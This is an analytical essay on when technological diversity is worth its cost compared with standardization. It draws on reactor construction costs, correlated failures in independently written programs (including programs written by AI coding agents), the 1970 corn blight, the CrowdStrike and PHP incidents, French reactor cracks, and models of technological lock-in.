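Way and colleagues combined learning with the portfolio theory that Awerbuch used for electricity. In their model, a planner must meet a fixed demand with two technologies that are perfect substitutes. Each technology becomes cheaper as its production accumulates, but its cost also moves up or down with random shocks that are independent of those to the other technology. The planner minimizes the expected total cost plus λ times the variance of that total, where λ measures how much the planner dislikes risk.

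If λ is zero, the best choice is always to put everything into one technology. A high λ favors a mixture, and the best shares change smoothly as the assumptions change. At intermediate values of λ, the best shares can jump. In one example, technology A has a learning rate of 29 percent and B has slightly larger shocks. When B's learning rate passes about 39 percent, the best mix switches from roughly 80 percent A to roughly 80 percent B. An error of one percentage point in estimating B's learning rate could therefore reverse the recommendation. Near the switching point, though, the two mixes are almost equally good by the planner's standard, so choosing the wrong one does little harm on average.

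Way and colleagues also found that a larger market favors specialization in the faster-learning technology, because there is more production to learn from. When demand is tiny compared with past production, learning hardly matters, and choosing technologies becomes an ordinary financial portfolio problem. Correlated shocks reduce the benefit of diversification, as they do in Awerbuch's portfolios.

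The model includes only risk, because the planner knows how widely costs may vary. It omits the possibility that a hidden flaw could force a country to abandon a technology altogether. It gives a good account of what a country loses by splitting production, but it can understate what the country gains.

Van den Bergh (2008), in *Optimal diversity*, added a different benefit, that two technologies can combine to produce a third, as combustion and electric engines do in a hybrid car. Depending on the assumptions, the best policy can be to specialize in either technology, no matter which, to specialize in a particular one, or to split investment equally or unequally.

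Zeppini and van den Bergh (2013), in *Optimal Diversity in Investments with Recombinant Innovation*, solved a version of this model mathematically. A share *w* of investment goes to one parent technology and the rest to the other, and the chance of a successful combination is highest when the two are equal. In the simplest case, the total value, compared with specializing completely, is:

*w*^*s* + (1 − *w*)^*s* + *C*^*s* × *w*^*s*(1 − *w*)^*s*

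The exponent *s* measures returns to scale. When *s* is above 1, doubling the investment in a technology more than doubles its value. *C* is larger when combination is more likely to succeed and when more money is available to develop the result. If *C* is zero and *s* is above 1, specialization is always better. If *C* is 1, an equal split is better as long as *s* is below about 1.27. When the chance of combination also grows with the total amount invested, an equal split becomes more attractive over longer periods, because the parent technologies need time to develop.

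The case for diversity here depends on the questionable assumption that the money for developing the third technology comes from a separate budget, which a country that specializes cannot use. With *C* at 1, that budget could be a quarter of the investment in the parents. At an *s* of 1.2, the equal split is worth 1.06, compared with 1 for specialization. But if the specializing country could put the extra quarter into its chosen technology, it would get 1.25^1.2, or about 1.31. It would do at least as well as the diversified country for any *s* of 1 or more.

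This happens because the model values the new technology only at its development cost, discounted for the chance of failure. A combination such as the jet engine may be worth far more than that, but someone would have to show it separately.

### Reactor construction costs in France and the United States

Nuclear power is a useful test of how much standardization saves, because France and the United States built similar kinds of reactors in different ways. In France, the state utility EDF managed the construction of every reactor and bought them all from one manufacturer. In the United States, many utilities ordered reactors from several manufacturers and often changed the designs.

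Grubler (2010), in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, found that French nuclear costs rose about 3.5-fold between the units of 1974 and those finished after 1990, despite standardization and stable regulation. This looked like "negative learning", in which a technology becomes more expensive as people gain experience with it.

Grubler had to estimate the costs from EDF's yearly investment reports. In 2012, France's national audit office published the actual construction costs, and Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012) used them to correct his estimate in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*. Grubler's figures for the early reactors were accurate, but those for the later ones were too high. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque found that the cost per kilowatt rose about 1.5-fold, from €836 at Fessenheim in 1978 to €1,251 at Civaux in 2002, in 2010 prices. That comparison somewhat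 understates the increase, because Chooz, finished two years before Civaux, cost €1,635 per kilowatt, almost twice as much as Fessenheim.

American costs rose far more. *Nuclear reactors' construction costs* (Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, 2013) reports an almost 14-fold increase, from about €600 per kilowatt at Turkey Point 3 in 1972 to about €8,500 at Shoreham in 1989. This difference fits the case for standardization, but the countries also differed in regulation and in how they organized construction. The number of American safety guidelines grew from three in 1970 to 143 by 1978. Changing rules can raise costs directly and also prevent manufacturers from repeating a design, so some of the apparent cost of diversity may be a cost of regulation.

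France's reactor fleet was less standardized than its reputation suggests. France built six types of reactor in three sizes, and several times switched to a new type just as it was gaining experience with the old one. The rise in average cost therefore does not rule out learning within each type.

The published costs per kilowatt give mixed evidence of such learning. In two of the later series, P4 and N4, the second pair of reactors cost about 24 percent less than the first. But costs rose slightly over the three pairs of the earliest series, and the nine pairs of the largest series ranged from €822 to €1,247 with no steady fall.

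Escobar Rangel and Lévêque estimated that each earlier reactor of the same type reduced costs by about 0.6 percent, while experience with reactors in general brought no saving. They had only 29 pairs of reactors, and size, experience and construction time had all increased together, so an ordinary regression could not separate their effects. They instead used a method that first combines related variables. The direction of their result is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

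Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel combined the French and American data, which gave them more to compare. They found significant savings only when the same firm managed construction of the same model again. A 1 percent increase in this kind of experience reduced costs by about 0.124 percent. They interpret this as a 12.4 percent saving on the second unit, but compounding the effect over a full doubling gives about 8 percent. At that learning rate, two designs cost about 9 percent more than one, and the break-even in the earlier example falls from 2.6 to about 0.9 percent.

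Diversity also slowed construction, perhaps because regulators had to assess more designs and suppliers had to make more kinds of parts. On Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel's two main sets of estimates, going from one model under construction to two in equal shares would raise costs by about 35 or 73 percent through delay alone. Adding these figures to the lost learning gives a break-even of about 5 or 10 percent. The figures differ mostly because the estimated effect of delay on cost falls by almost half when the researchers also account for patents.

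Their data on construction times in six countries support the link between diversity and delay, but other things matter more. Japan was building a fairly diverse set of reactor models and took about four years to build a reactor. Britain had the least diverse set of the six, yet its reactors took more than eight years. The link appears only after controlling for lasting differences between countries.

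The evidence on reactor size is contradictory. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque found that larger French reactors cost more per kilowatt, but Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel found that, across both countries, a reactor 10 percent larger cost about 5 percent less per kilowatt, even after allowing for its longer construction time. A planner should therefore be cautious about counting economies of scale from larger reactors as a benefit of standardization.

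The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* disputes the idea that nuclear power has "intrinsic negative learning". The institute campaigns for nuclear power, but the corrected French figures support its argument. They suggest that costs rose because designs changed and reactors got larger, not because France built more of them. The same evidence makes diversity look more expensive, since it implies that France would have saved money by changing designs less often.

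### Faster innovation and shared interfaces

One reply is that diversity can reduce costs in the long run by speeding up innovation. Stirling cites Gibbons and Metcalfe, who found that an industry's rate of progress tends to be proportional to the variety within it. But the progress could instead cause the variety, because a fast-moving industry attracts companies with new designs.

Innovation also does not always make a technology cheaper. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel found that reactors cost more to build when a country had a larger stock of nuclear patents. They think this is because most nuclear innovation aimed to improve safety. Buyers may have received a better reactor for the extra money, so construction costs alone cannot show whether the innovation was worthwhile.

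Another reply is that technologies can differ in some parts and share others. Coal plants and wind farms can supply the same grid because both deliver electricity at a standard voltage and frequency. Manufacturers can standardize the connection, and perhaps the transformers and control rooms, while the power sources remain different.

Suppose two designs share parts that make up 60 percent of their cost. Splitting production then reduces the experience gained only on the parts that make up the other 40 percent, so at a learning rate of 20 percent the extra cost falls from 25 to 10 percent. The break-even chance of a flaw falls to about 1 percent, but it now counts only flaws in the parts that differ, because a flaw in the shared parts would disable both designs.

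If hidden flaws are spread across the parts in proportion to their cost, sharing parts brings almost no net benefit. A 1 percent chance of a flaw in 40 percent of the design corresponds to a 2.5 percent chance for the whole, nearly the same as the original break-even. Sharing is worthwhile when designers can standardize the expensive but well-understood parts and vary the parts most likely to have hidden flaws.

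## Checking that the options do not share a failure

If the same cause can disable several technologies in a system, counting them overstates how well the system is protected. A single flaw can stop four designs that depend on the same component, supplier or mistaken belief. Engineers call this a common-mode failure.

Shared failures quickly reduce the benefit of a second design. In the earlier example, a second design raised the normal cost from 1 to 1.25, losing the whole system cost 10, and reserves covered the loss of half. Let *c* be the chance that one design fails when the other does. Two designs then cost 1.25 + 10*qc* on average, compared with 1 + 10*q* for one, so the second design pays for itself only if *q* exceeds 0.025/(1 − *c*):

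| Chance that the second design fails when the first does | Break-even chance of a flaw |
|---|---|
| No higher than usual (independent flaws) | 2.6% |
| 25% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 90% | 25% |

This *c* is the similarity between two technologies, or 1 minus the distance used in D. Analysts usually have to infer it from the technologies' attributes, but in software they can measure it by running many programs on the same inputs and counting how often they fail together.

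### Why separately made programs fail together

In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program to the same specification, and the system uses the answer most of the programs give. Its advocates hoped that the programs would also fail independently. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why independent failure is unlikely.

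Some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others. Let θ be the difficulty of an input, meaning the share of all the programs that teams might write that would fail on it. If two teams work separately, the chance that both of their programs fail on that input is θ². Averaging over all inputs gives:

chance that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail on a randomly chosen input would be the square of their average failure probability. The actual probability is higher by the variance in failure probability across inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Even teams that never communicate will therefore produce programs that fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

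Suppose half of all programs fail on each of 1 percent of inputs, and 0.5 percent of programs fail on each of the other 99 percent. A typical program then fails on 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.005, or just under 1 percent of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on about 0.01 percent of inputs. They actually fail together on 0.01 × 0.25 + 0.99 × 0.000025, or about 0.25 percent, which is 25 times as often. When one program fails, the other has about a 25 percent chance of failing too.

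A majority vote among three such programs is wrong on about 0.5 percent of inputs, half as many as a single program. If the programs failed independently, it would be wrong on 0.03 percent. Adding more programs hardly helps, because the majority is wrong half the time on the hard inputs however many programs vote. If 60 percent of programs failed on the hard inputs, adding programs would make the majority wrong more often on those inputs. Eckhardt and Lee thought such extreme cases unlikely and considered another example more reasonable, in which no more than 10 percent of programs fail on any input. In that example, a vote among five programs reduces the failure rate about a hundredfold, compared with more than a hundred-thousandfold if the programs failed independently.

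The model assumes that all the programs come from the same population of programmers. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended it in 1989 to programs made by different methods, where the inputs that are hard for one method may not be hard for another. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative. If the 1 percent of inputs that are hard for each method are easy for the other, joint failures in the example fall about 25 percent below the independent rate. Using different methods therefore helps most when they tend to fail on different inputs.

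The same reasoning applies to physical technologies if we treat the circumstances they face as their "inputs". A drought, for example, can reduce both hydropower and the river water that cools nuclear plants.

### Experiments with students and AI coding agents

The best-known test of independence is in Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, which compared 27 programs written by students at two universities. Each program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million test cases and checked their answers against those of a program they trusted.

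Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed about 700 times in a million tests. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as would be expected if failures were independent. In two tests, eight programs failed together. The published counts imply that an average pair of programs failed together 13 times, about 26 times as often as you would expect from squaring the average failure rate.

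Some programmers made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its numbers. Three points lie on a line when the angle between them is either zero or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Students at different universities made overlapping errors, and Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused them.

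Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and several former students objected that the programmers had followed no rigorous development method and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They pointed to their own experiment, in which only one identical pair appeared among 82 faults found before acceptance. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that different faults can make programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults does not test independence. They also cited a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities, which one of the critics, John Kelly, had worked on. Its results also contradicted independence.

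The critics may be right that better methods would reduce shared failures, but they had no controlled comparison to show it. The disagreement about what counts as a failure was more useful. If three programs give three different wrong answers, a voting system can detect the problem. Knight and Leveson counted this as a failure because the system delivers no answer. That standard is right for a system that must keep working, but too strict for one that can stop safely. Swedish railways, for example, used pairs of programs that turned the signals red when their outputs differed.

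Voting was still worthwhile. In Knight and Leveson's data, a majority vote of three programs failed about 40 times per million tests, compared with 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed about 1.5 times per million.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which can write, run and correct programs with little help. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to make 69 attempts, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the initial tests. In the million tests that followed, 27 programs never failed. At least two programs failed together in 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

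That ratio of 3.7 misleadingly makes the agents look more independent than the students. One program failed 10,469 times, and its chance overlaps with the others account for roughly three-quarters of the 115. Within each programming language, joint failures were 17 to 155 times the predicted number.

Most of the failing programs made the same geometric mistake. They had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. Switching to another agent or language often made no difference. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different agents in which both had failures, 87 failed on exactly the same tests.

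Three-program voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, a smaller improvement than the students' programs achieved. The published totals are consistent with a group of about 18 programs that all failed the same 419 tests. If two of the three programs came from that group, voting could not help. Ron and colleagues conclude that N-version programming with agents is useful. Although 68 percent of the trios had no failures, so did 56 percent of the single programs, so much of the trios' success came from the many programs that already passed every test.

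*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of tasks, with 224 programming problems, twelve models and five languages. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved completely from 88 to 91 percent. That increase was 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have given, and the figure fell to 24 percent when all five programs came from the same model. Changing the prompt had almost no effect.

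The best pair of models reached 97 percent, but the strongest model alone reached 98 percent. Nogueira and colleagues therefore advise testing the best single model before paying for several. They did not test the largest models, and they left out problems that almost every program solved or failed, so the exact percentages may differ elsewhere. Their inspection of the code supports a more general warning that programs can fail in different patterns and still share a cause. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most had the same underlying error.

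### Corn hybrids with one cytoplasm

In 1970, American farmers planted many different corn hybrids, but nearly all had inherited the same cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus, from their mother plants. Seed companies used this "Texas" cytoplasm because it made plants male-sterile, which let the companies produce hybrid seed without paying workers to remove the pollen-bearing tassels by hand.

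A new race of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight was especially harmful to plants with this cytoplasm. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024) puts the loss at about 16 percent of the American crop, worth about $8 billion today. A diversity index based on the hybrids' names would have shown a diverse crop, even though there was almost no diversity in their cytoplasm.

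The weakness was partly known before the epidemic. Researchers had identified the new race in the Philippines in 1961 (Bruns 2017, *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*), and in the spring of 1970 the plant pathologist Art Hooker warned that the hybrids' varied parent lines hid a shared cytoplasm (AgWeb, *When the Corn Died*). *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned* argues that the epidemic was bad luck rather than a blunder by breeders. That is a fair defense of adopting a useful technology but a weaker defense of adopting it almost everywhere, because limiting its share would have reduced the loss even if no one had expected the blight.

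### CrowdStrike and PHP

In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Dan Geer and six other security specialists warned that because nearly everyone relied on Microsoft Windows, one flaw could affect most of the world's computers at once. They suggested that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in government or in any critical industry.

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers' Windows computers a faulty update. Its detection rules used 21 pieces of data, but the software on the computers supplied only 20. The software tried to read the missing item from memory it should not have used, and Windows crashed. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1 percent of those running Windows. But CrowdStrike's customers included airlines, hospitals and banks, so the harm was far out of proportion to that share. Delta Air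 Lines alone canceled about 7,000 flights.

Geer and colleagues were mainly worried about attackers, whereas this failure came from a company paid to protect its customers. The limit Geer and colleagues proposed would still have helped, because CrowdStrike's customers could keep using their Mac and Linux computers. But most Windows computers also kept working because they did not run CrowdStrike's software, so measuring the diversity of operating systems would have shown only part of the danger.

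As a precaution, some customers had set some of their machines to run older versions of the software. This did not protect them, because CrowdStrike sent detection rules through a separate channel that ignored the setting.

In October 2026, many people feared a larger failure because researchers had found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. The flaws could let an attacker run commands on a web server without a password. Recorded Future's *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026) explains that the flaws were in PHP itself, so they potentially exposed sites built with WordPress, Drupal and Joomla, three competing systems that all use it. PHP's developers had to release fixes for four versions.

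*5 Things To Know About 'Critical' PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz described 70 percent of the internet as affected, a figure that measures exposure rather than harm. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attempts to use the flaws began on October 17, four days before the fixes came out, and that mass activity followed shortly after the fixes. On the day of the fixes, Recorded Future noted that the available reports did not establish how many attacks had succeeded. A shared weakness makes widespread failure possible, but the harm also depends on how quickly people respond and what attackers do.

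### Cracks in French reactors

In 2021 the French utility EDF found cracks in pipes that carry emergency cooling water to its Civaux 1 reactor. Inspectors had been looking for cracks caused by repeated heating and cooling, but laboratory tests in December showed stress corrosion, in which mechanical stress and the chemistry of the water together damage the metal. Engineers had thought the stainless steel in these pipes was resistant to it.

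EDF shut down all four reactors of the same type, the N4, and brought forward inspections at several others. France's nuclear regulator, ASN, reports that the shape of the pipes was one of the main factors in the failure. The most exposed reactors were the four N4s and twelve of another large type, the P'4. Together they made up 16 of France's 56 reactors and about a third of its nuclear capacity. Most of the older, smaller reactors were less susceptible, so the design changes that had made the French program more expensive also limited this failure.

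French nuclear output fell 23 percent, from about 361 terawatt-hours in 2021 to 279 in 2022. Corrosion and maintenance delays from the pandemic both contributed. That same year, Russia cut its gas deliveries to Europe. The two losses had unrelated causes, but each left Europe with less energy to make up for the other.

Nobody had expected this kind of crack in these pipes, but ASN had warned in 2013 that the electricity system needed enough spare capacity to cope with a fault affecting many reactors at once. Planners can therefore prepare for a shared failure without knowing what will cause it.

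### How to look for shared failures

These cases suggest a way of checking a set of options. An analyst begins by listing what each option needs in order to keep working, and then looks for anything that appears on more than one list:

| What options may share | Past example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Several pipelines carrying Russian gas | Who produces the supply, not just who delivers it |
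| Designs and components | Texas cytoplasm; PHP | Parts within parts, including those bought from others |
| Data and specifications | Programs written from one specification | Whether an error in one source would reach every option |
| Training | Programmers making the same geometric mistakes | Where designers and operators learned their methods |
| Maintenance | French inspections aimed at another kind of crack | Which faults the usual inspections would miss |
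| Update channels | CrowdStrike's detection rules | Who can change every option at the same time |

Tracing components can be slow. After the PHP flaws became public, companies such as Cisco and Palo Alto Networks had to check their own products for them (Kovacs, 2026, *Tech and Security Companies Respond to PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities*). An organization that already has a list of components can check much faster, so the list is useful even if it does not reveal a problem in advance.

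The analyst then works out how much of the service depends on each shared item. Suppose a hospital buys five systems from five companies, each handling a fifth of its work, and four of them need the same cloud provider. Losing that provider would stop 80 percent of the hospital's work despite its five suppliers. The hospital should plan for that loss even if the provider has never failed.

A list shows only the connections that someone thought to look for, so the next step is to test whether the options fail together. For software, the simplest test is to run every option on the same inputs. If failures are independent, a program that fails *F* of *T* tests and another that fails *G* should share *FG*/*T* failures on average. For example, two programs that fail 6 and 5 of 30 tests should share one failure on average, so four shared failures would be a clear warning. The inputs should include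 extreme cases, because Nogueira and colleagues found that failures overlapped even more on those than on ordinary inputs.

Another test changes one suspected cause and keeps everything else the same. According to an account from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025), researchers planted inbred corn lines before the blight epidemic that were genetically identical except for their cytoplasm. The lines with Texas cytoplasm were susceptible to disease and the others were resistant, which pointed to the cytoplasm as the cause.

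Operators of systems already in use can switch off a shared item under controlled conditions and see what stops. For example, a company might disconnect its main cloud provider for an hour at night. These drills can reveal dependencies that nobody listed, but only dependencies on the item that was switched off.

Testing can rule out frequent joint failures much more easily than rare ones. If two options never fail together in *n* independent tests, the chance of a joint failure is below 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a joint failure. Running that many tests is easy for a small program but impossible for a nuclear reactor, so reactor operators have to rely more on tracing and on inspection records. Even a million tests provide little evidence about conditions they do not include.

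Testing can make options more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging can make programs more reliable but less diverse. If every team uses the same tests, they will all remove the faults those tests reveal and keep the faults the tests miss. Knight and Leveson used a different set of acceptance tests for each program partly for this reason.

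The analyst can use the results to estimate *c* and recalculate whether a second option is worth its cost. If *c* is high, the main choices are to replace the shared item in some of the options, keep reserves that do not need it, or save money by using a single option. The analyst should repeat the check after any major repair, merger or update, because each can create a new connection between the options.

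### Repairing a uniform system once

Supporters of standardization reply that a uniform system is easier to protect. Engineers can inspect one design thoroughly, and when they find a flaw, they can develop one repair and use it everywhere.

One thoroughly inspected design is sometimes safer than two that are inspected less thoroughly. Suppose thorough inspection halves a single design's chance of a hidden flaw, from *q* to *q*/2. With the two designs, the chance of losing both is *cq*, where *c* is the chance that the second fails if the first does. The single design is then less likely to cause a total loss whenever *c* is above 50 percent.

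The corn blight also supports the reply. The epidemic lasted one season, because pathologists quickly found the cause and seed companies replaced the Texas cytoplasm. Farmers bought new hybrid seed each year anyway, so they had nothing already installed to remove. However, North Dakota State University's *Maternal Inheritance and Maternal Effects* notes that workers had to remove the tassels by hand again, and that the replacement hybrids did not perform as well. Even this quick recovery depended on other kinds of corn still being available.

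CrowdStrike's engineers withdrew the faulty update after 78 minutes, but that did not restart the computers that had already crashed. Technicians had to apply the same repair to many of them one at a time, which took days.

A shared failure matters most when repairs are slow and every unit must stop until it is repaired. Suppose 16 reactors each need six months of work and there are enough crews to repair four at a time. The last reactor returns after two years. If all 16 must stop on the first day, the country loses 20 reactor-years of output, compared with eight if each could run until its repair began.

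In France, standardization did make the response easier. EDF developed one ultrasonic method for measuring the cracks and decided to replace the most vulnerable pipes on all 16 of the most exposed reactors. Output recovered to about 320 terawatt-hours in 2023 and 362 in 2024.

But reactors with the same design still differed. In early 2023 EDF found a crack at Penly 1 that was 23 millimeters deep in a wall 27 millimeters thick. Laka's *Stress corrosion* records that EDF had considered this pipe safe, partly because of its shape. Workers had repaired the weld while building the plant, which had changed the stresses in the metal. Simon's *Stress Corrosion Cracking in French Reactors* (2024) reports that all the stress corrosion cracks at least 6 millimeters deep were in repaired welds, though many other repaired welds had none. Temperatures inside the pipes also varied between plants of the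 same design.

EDF therefore could not inspect one reactor and assume that the others were in the same condition. By February 2024 it had carried out 972 weld inspections and found 54 cracks more than 2 millimeters deep, and it still had more than 300 welds to inspect. According to Nuclear Engineering International, tests in June 2025 showed signs of possible new defects at Civaux 2, in pipes that EDF had already repaired. The regulator had not yet confirmed whether they were stress corrosion.

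The French reactors were similar enough to share a flaw, but their differences meant they had to be inspected separately. EDF is planning at least six reactors of a new standard design, the EPR2. European regulators recommend that builders of new reactors minimise weld repairs and that operators keep a record of each repair for as long as the plant runs, so that inspectors know where supposedly identical reactors differ.

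## Recognising lock-in before it closes off alternatives

When EDF found cracks in its reactors, France could not simply switch to another technology, because it relied on nuclear power for most of its electricity. Dependence like this builds up while a technology is working well and nobody has a reason to replace it. Anyone who wants to keep alternatives open therefore has to notice lock-in before harm appears.

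### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". More study at the start cannot fully solve this because, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, many effects become evident only after people have widely adopted a technology and built other activities around it.

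Collingridge advised preferring technologies that make mistakes easier to deal with. Genus and Stirling review his criteria in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and repair it cheaply. It is easy to control if the remedy costs little, and when nobody can estimate that cost, Collingridge recommended options with low fixed costs. It is flexible if other options stay open. It is insensitive to error if the wrong choice costs little more than the right one would have. A decision can have one of these qualities without another. For example, choosing a slightly clumsy design of electrical plug is insensitive to error because it does users little harm, but it is hard to control because replacing the plug in every home would be expensive.

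One of Collingridge's cases was electricity planning. Planners feared shortages more than idle plants, so they made generous forecasts of demand and built large power stations to meet them. Customers then used more electricity because it was plentiful, which made the forecasts look right and justified more building. Collingridge called this the "hedging circle". Expansion looked like the cautious choice because planners considered only the consequences of supplying too little.

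Overestimating demand leads to more excess capacity when plants take longer to build. *Innovation Pathway Study*, a history of American nuclear power by Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues (2016), reports that electricity demand grew by 7.4 percent a year before the 1973 oil embargo and by 2.9 percent a year from 1975 to 2000. A company that expected the earlier rate to continue and ordered plants that took ten years to build would have ended up with 53 percent more capacity than it needed. With plants that took two years, the excess would have been 9 percent before the company could correct its orders.

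Genus and Stirling acknowledge that Collingridge's preference for small steps conflicts with problems such as climate change, which may require large and rapid changes. Small steps can add up to a transformation, but they may take too long.

### How lock-in builds up

A technology has *increasing returns* when it gets cheaper or better as more people use it. This happens partly because its makers learn from experience, and the makers of a rival technology that nobody buys don't get that chance.

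*Sunk capital* is money that owners cannot recover. Suppose an existing power plant costs £30 per megawatt-hour to run, and a new type would cost £45 including construction. The owner will sensibly keep the old plant, even if the new type would be cheaper for someone starting from nothing. If the old plant turns out to cause harm, replacing it is worthwhile only when the harm exceeds £15 per megawatt-hour.

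*Network effects* make a technology more useful to each user as others adopt it. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry on economic history, gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. A railway benefits from using the same gauge as the lines it connects to, even if another gauge would suit its own trains better.

Skills tie people to the technology they trained on. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, extends the point to organizations, whose internal codes and communication channels resemble long-lasting machinery. People also rely on shared expectations about what others will do, and a change of technology upsets those expectations.

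Institutions may have an interest in continuing with an established technology. Until 1974, for example, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Collingridge also worried about experts who depend on an established technology or dominate its field. Genus and Stirling give the example of the leading scientific authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

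### How early chance can decide the outcome

The economist W. Brian Arthur modeled lock-in in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, and developed the model in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but all of them gain more from a technology the more people have already adopted it.

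Suppose buyers choose between technologies A and B. Each buyer gets a benefit of 10 from the one they prefer and 6 from the other, plus 1 for every earlier adoption of the one they choose. At first, everyone buys the one they prefer. But once A is five adoptions ahead, even someone who prefers B gets more from A, because the lead adds 5 and the preference for B is worth only 4. From then on every buyer chooses A, and its lead keeps growing. The same happens with B if it gets five ahead first.

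Until one technology leads by five purchases, the lead moves up and down like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses. One of the two will eventually reach that lead, after 25 purchases on average. Each technology starts with a 50 percent chance of taking the market, but if the first three buyers happen to prefer A, its chance rises to 80 percent. If earlier adoptions did not make a technology more attractive to later buyers, the order in which buyers arrived would not matter in the long run, and each technology would keep about half the market.

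In the model, timing also matters to a government that wants to keep both technologies in use. A subsidy of just over 1 is enough to get a buyer who prefers B to choose it when A is five ahead, but the subsidy has to exceed 46 when A is 50 ahead. Arthur concludes that standard taxes and subsidies cannot easily reverse lock-in.

The two technologies in this example are equally good. In another of Arthur's examples, a worse one wins, and chance plays no part. The first adopter would get a payoff of 10 from A and 4 from B, and so chooses A, and everyone who follows has even more reason to do the same. But B improves faster with use, and would have been the better technology once more than 30 people had adopted it.

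### How light water came to dominate nuclear power

Most of the world's nuclear power plants use light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* notes that in the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate. The economist Robin Cowan explained the change in *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990). The US Navy chose light water because it wanted a compact reactor for submarines. The government then wanted a civilian plant quickly, partly for Cold War prestige, so it adapted naval technology for the Shippingport plant, which opened in 1957. Light water therefore had a head start before anyone had compared the designs as commercial power plants.

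General Electric and Westinghouse extended this lead by selling complete plants at a fixed price, General Electric from 1963 and Westinghouse soon after. Both lost heavily on these contracts, but the low prices persuaded utilities that the technology was ready. In about a year and a half, utilities ordered 44 more plants without fixed prices. According to Gillespie and colleagues, utilities had ordered 70 gigawatts of capacity by the time the first full-scale commercial plants came into service.

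Gillespie and colleagues give chance a smaller role in the failure of the rival reactor designs. The Atomic Energy Commission had funded several other designs, and light-water reactors proved the most economical and reliable in its experiments and demonstrations.

This is evidence in favor of light water, but the comparison was limited. Of the 13 demonstration plants that Gillespie and colleagues list, eight used light water. The other five each had a different design: sodium-graphite, fast breeder, organic-moderated, heavy-water and gas-cooled. The breeder never entered commercial operation, but neither did Pathfinder, a light-water plant with an unusual system for superheating its steam. The gas-cooled plant started only in 1967, when utilities were already ordering light-water reactors in large numbers.

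A single failed plant is weak evidence against a whole family of designs. Suppose the first plant has a 50 percent chance of failing if the design is sound and a 90 percent chance if it is not. Someone who gave the design an even chance of being sound beforehand should still give it a 36 percent chance after the failure.

Light water's rivals have some clear advantages. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power Reactors* explains that reactors with graphite or heavy water can run on natural uranium, which needs no enrichment, and that some can refuel without shutting down. But nobody knows what these designs would have cost if manufacturers had built as many of them as of light-water reactors. The history is good evidence that light water got ahead partly for reasons unrelated to its merits as a power source, but much weaker evidence that a better design lost.

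### The dispute over QWERTY

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that markets often lock in an inferior technology. Their paper *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* separates three situations that people tend to confuse. An early choice may persist when the alternatives were no better. A choice may turn out badly in a way nobody could have foreseen. Or people may keep a worse technology even though someone knows of a better one and a feasible way to adopt it. Liebowitz and Margolis count only the third situation, an avoidable mistake, as a market failure, and they argue that it requires very restrictive conditions.

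In Arthur's second example, buyers who knew that B would become better could all choose it from the start. The owner of B could also subsidize the first adopters and recover the money from later ones. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that Sony's Betamax video recorders had almost no competition in the United States for nearly two years, yet VHS machines, which could record for longer, outsold them within months of launching in 1977.

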